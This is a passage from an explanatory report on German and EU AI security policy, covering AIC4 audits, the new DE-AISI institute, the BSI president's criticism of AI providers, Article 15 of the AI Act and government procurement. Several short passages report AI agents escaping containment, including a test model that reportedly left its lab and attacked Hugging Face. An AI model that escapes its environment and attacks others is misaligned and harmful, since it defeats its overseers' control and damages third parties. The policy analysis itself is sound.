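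Cloud providers also change their models often, and Mock and colleagues found no agreement on how long a test result stays valid or when an auditor should return. If the shop reads a report from March and the provider replaces the model in April, the report describes a model the shop is no longer using. The BSI's advice to ask for a new report every year does little to solve this.

No public figure seems to exist for the number of AIC4 audits. The BSI cannot supply one, since neither providers nor auditors report to it. Individual audits become known because companies advertise them. Cognigy's *Explainable AI*, for instance, promotes an AIC4-audited platform for automated customer service, the kind of product the online shop might buy. For the finance catalogue, an auditor at usd said in August 2025 that such audits were already under way, but gave no number. Without figures, nobody can tell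 whether AIC4 became a common requirement in contracts or remained a selling point for a few providers.

The TÜV association (TÜV-Verband) wants to go further than voluntary audits. Its white paper *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, written with the TÜV AI.Lab, calls for independent tests of the most capable AI models and an internationally binding security framework. The association's members would earn money from such tests, but that does not make the proposal wrong.

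Under the German bill that the BSI discussed in March 2026, the BSI and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, would jointly write binding requirements for testing the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The aim is for all supervisory authorities to apply the same standard. The two agencies would then have to decide some of the questions that AIC4 leaves to the provider, including how much robustness is enough.

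## Germany's AI security institute and the BSI's criticism of voluntary commitments

On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to found an AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, whose members are ministers and representatives of the security agencies. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the decision came more than two years after Germany endorsed the idea of such institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

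Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, probably added some urgency to Germany's plan for an AI security institute. Anthropic had delayed the model's release because it could find security holes in operating systems. The German government at first had no access to it, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the institute gained wider attention when Germans began to debate whether criminals could use Mythos against the country's banks.

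### Who does what

According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, the council tasked the institute with analysing the capabilities and risks of modern AI models, working with similar institutes abroad, and developing common standards with them. The council was mainly interested in what advanced models mean for cybersecurity in Germany.

The institute started work in Berlin on 31 August without a ceremony or photo call, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). The digital and interior ministries set it up together, according to Invest in Berlin. For now it is a virtual institute that draws on the existing capacities of the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. A spokesperson for the digital ministry reportedly said in early August that this core was already running.

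The BSI covers "security", which here means protection against cyberattacks, and the Federal Network Agency covers "safety", which means whether a model itself becomes dangerous. The BSI's remit therefore matches the scope of the 2023 guidelines, which excluded safety. In practice, the two areas are hard to separate. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company's servers, both agencies would have to examine the same logs, because the incident is a security problem for the victim and a safety problem for the developer.

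The government wants the institute to grow and cover more subjects in a second phase. It is supposed to assess the opportunities of AI as well as the risks, and to share security findings with companies and civil society. Those findings would matter to the online shop from the earlier examples, which has nobody to study new attacks on the model it rents. Proposals in the German debate would add biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control over AI to the institute's subjects.

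The government has no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, and will build it up step by step. Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported this on 27 October, summarising the government's answer to a parliamentary question. Outside proposals for its funding range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute, the model for the German one, has £66 million.

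More funding alone would not solve the institute's staffing problem, because German budget rules forbid federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn, and AI researchers can earn far more in industry. In its position paper *AI Security Institute* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom calls for a law that exempts the institute from this rule and eventually gives it access to classified material. Bitkom also wants one ministry clearly in charge and no duplication of the BSI's work.

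Pralle and colleagues suggest a limited company owned by the federal government, modeled on SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. SPRIND can decide for itself to pay more where it has compelling reasons, and can carry 30% of its yearly federal grant over into later years. But these freedoms come from a special statute, and a limited company without one would gain much less. In July the government could not yet give details of the institute's permanent legal form.

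The institute's permanent location has not been decided either. Saarland campaigned for Saarbrücken, where the BSI already has its two AI units, and the state's economy minister still hopes to win the second phase.

### Testing without a right of access

The institute may test a model before its release if the developer agrees, but it cannot stop a release or force a developer to hand over a model. Its mandate is scientific and technical, and the BSI has said that the institute will not regulate companies or supervise the market.

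There is a good argument for this. A developer that shows an unreleased model to outsiders reveals trade secrets and perhaps embarrassing weaknesses, and will do so more readily if the testers cannot punish it. However, the two agencies at the core of the institute do have enforcement powers. Pralle and colleagues describe how the Federal Network Agency could learn something in confidence through the institute, then use it to ask the European Commission to act against the developer. They recommend that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing about a particular developer.

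This safeguard is hard to arrange while the institute consists of those agencies, because a BSI employee who works on a confidential test will still know the results when doing other work. It requires separate staff, which the institute could have only after the expansion that the government has yet to plan.

The government has reported little testing so far. The BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not run its own tests of it by late October, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung* (2026), a trade site's account of the government's answers to parliament.

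### Plattner's criticism

On 22 October 2026, BSI president Claudia Plattner criticised all the large AI providers, American and Chinese, in an interview with the news magazine *Der Spiegel*. Plattner said they had paid far too little attention to the security of their systems and lacked the commitment and seriousness to prevent the resulting problems. Unternehmen-Heute's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit* carries a news agency's report of the interview, and Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026) gives the same main points.

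Plattner wants regulation that goes beyond companies' voluntary commitments and promises to be more careful next time. She says companies should prevent uncontrolled attacks by their systems or answer for the consequences, and warns that questions of liability could otherwise arise. This is more a threat than a proposal, since she did not call for a particular liability law. But it is firmer than the 2023 guidelines, which create no liability.

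Plattner's demand for technical rules is more original. For any AI agent, she wants to know what kind of AI it is, who owns it, who gave it its task and what it may do. She also wants a separate body to check whether companies follow the rules.

Plattner did not explain how such rules would work, but one version could require agents to carry digitally signed certificates. If the online shop had an agent that ordered stock from a wholesaler, the certificate would name the agent's model, the shop as its owner, the employee who commissioned the order and a spending limit of €5,000. The wholesaler's server would reject any agent without a valid certificate and any order above that limit. An agent used for an attack would look for a server that doesn't require a certificate, or steal one. Identification would therefore help investigators and careful companies more than it would prevent break-ins.

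The BSI's own recent work also has a gap concerning what an agent may do, because the G7 ingredient list for AI systems has no entry for autonomy.

As evidence, Plattner cited a steady stream of incidents with uncontrolled AI agents, but did not discuss any of them in the agency's report. The BSI did examine at least one, in which an OpenAI test model reportedly left its laboratory environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Such an incident is evidence that containment failed. It is weaker evidence that a company lacked seriousness, and it cannot support a verdict on every large provider in two countries. That would require knowing what each company spends on security, what its tests find and how quickly it acts on the findings. No company appears to have replied publicly to Plattner's remarks.

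### What the BSI told parliament in 2023

The BSI set out its views on regulation six months before it signed the guidelines. The Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023, and BSI (2023) contains the agency's written answers to 13 of the committee's 18 questions.

The BSI wanted regulation to depend on the risk of each application, and welcomed the draft AI Act for taking this approach. The same language model would face light requirements in a chatbot that recommends shoes and strict ones in a system that helps run a power grid. The BSI therefore saw no need to treat generative AI differently from other AI, or to set a separate threshold for it. It preferred general security standards for all AI on the EU market, with additional standards for each industry.

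It also noted that companies would have to prove that they met the requirements, but that suitable test criteria, methods and tools did not yet exist. The BSI has since published catalogues to try to supply them.

Some of the answers sound similar to Plattner's demands. The BSI wanted powerful systems kept out of critical areas until they had passed effective tests. It also thought it desirable for government bodies or researchers to get confidential access to the parameters of large and important models, but only to develop better ways of detecting AI-written text. It rejected the call by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, because nobody could effectively check whether developers complied. Plattner's call for a body that checks compliance reflects the same concern.

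The BSI already supported binding rules before it signed any guidelines, so it did not move from voluntary guidance to binding rules between 2023 and 2026. But in 2023 it wanted to regulate according to how customers use a system, whereas in 2026 Plattner was talking about the conduct of developers and of the agents themselves. A rule that grades risk by application can't grade a model that escapes during a laboratory test, because the model has no customer or application yet. In 2023 the BSI left blank a committee question about the next stages of generative AI that mentioned agents.

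### What is binding now

Article 15 is the central cybersecurity provision of the EU's AI Act. It requires providers of high-risk systems to build them with an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain that level throughout the systems' life. The systems must resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must cover data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

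Much of this could come from the 2023 guidelines, including the word "appropriate". Unlike with the guidelines, an authority can order corrections and impose fines, but the duty covers only high-risk systems. If the online shop uses an AI system to sort job applications, that system is likely to fall under the high-risk rules. The shop's customer chatbot most likely does not, and the 2023 guidelines are still only advice for it.

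The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for the rules for most high-risk AI systems to start applying. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for most of them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

Germany's implementing law, the KI-MIG, came into force on 29 July 2026. It makes the Federal Network Agency the main market surveillance authority and the contact point for complaints. Authorities that already supervise an industry, such as BaFin for banks and insurers, keep that role. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) welcomed the law for finally settling who is responsible for what.

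The BSI's place in this system is less clear. The March bill would have had the BSI help write the test requirements for high-risk systems, but the announcement of the finished law, Bundesnetzagentur (2026), does not mention it. The omission suggests that companies will deal mainly with other authorities, but parliament may still have kept the plan, since a short press release can easily leave out a supporting role.

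The AI Act also goes further than the BSI had asked in 2023. It places duties on the makers of general-purpose models regardless of how the models are used, and for the most powerful models these duties include cybersecurity. The Commission's AI Office supervises the makers. The big developers are therefore already subject to some law beyond the self-commitments that Plattner considers insufficient, but a German agency does not enforce it.

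### The government as a customer

A government can also make security advice binding without a new law by writing it into its contracts. Two answers to parliament in October 2026 give some idea of how far the federal government wants to go.

The €250 million cited for secure AI is the ceiling of a framework contract that lets federal bodies order "secure and sovereign" AI platform services on agreed terms. It is not the new institute's budget, and the government may spend much less. Whether the contract improves security depends on its requirements.

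The other answer concerns software that the government buys. Its standard IT contract terms do not require suppliers to disclose which parts of the code an AI wrote. The government views coding assistants favourably because they can speed up development and improve quality. ITZBund, the federal government's IT service provider, has additional clauses for sensitive projects, and employees are supposed to be trained before using an assistant.

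The case against a disclosure rule is fairly strong. Programmers accept, reject and rewrite an assistant's suggestions line by line, so a supplier could rarely say honestly which parts the AI wrote. A security hole is also equally dangerous whoever wrote it, and a buyer should test all of the code. But a supplier could name its tools without marking every line, which would give an authority most of the benefit of disclosure. If researchers discovered that a popular assistant had been making the same mistake in login pages for a year, an authority that knew which suppliers used it could start with their software instead of searching everything. The time saved matters because the BSI expects AI to shorten the period between the discovery of a security hole and the first attacks on it.

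### Did voluntary guidance fail?

Critics of voluntary commitments can point out that leading developers, including OpenAI, contributed to the 2023 guidelines and therefore knew what they recommended. The guidelines advised providers to restrict the actions a model can trigger and to consider what happens if it behaves unexpectedly. Less than three years later, a model from one of the contributors reportedly attacked another company, and the head of an agency that signed the guidelines accused the whole industry of lacking seriousness. On this view, if well-informed and well-funded companies still do too little, they lack a reason to do more, and another guideline would not change that. *Frontier-KI*, published by manage it, reported in November that the TÜV association had called for independent tests, which supports the same argument.

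This argument has a gap because the guidelines dealt mainly with attacks on AI systems, while the incidents that worry Plattner involve attacks by AI systems. A company could have followed all the advice on poisoned data and stolen weights and still have lost control of an agent.

The guidelines can be defended as a first step, given what was possible in 2023. A regulator cannot enforce a requirement that nobody knows how to test, and the BSI had told parliament that the tests were missing. Agencies from 18 countries could agree on advice within months, whereas a treaty would have taken years. The advice then fed into a British code and a European standard, and technical rules often become firmer in this way. The BSI was also supporting the AI Act at the time, so it was not offering the guidelines as a substitute for law.

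This defence can excuse any delay. A first step needs a second one within a reasonable time, but by late 2026 the start of Article 15 had become uncertain and the new institute had no long-term budget.

Nobody has measured how many providers followed the guidelines, so there is no data to settle the dispute. The answer may also differ between companies. An online shop mainly needs to learn what can go wrong with a chatbot, and good free advice helps with that. A large developer already employs people who know, but it may lack a reason to delay a release by another month, and the 2023 guidelines could not provide one.
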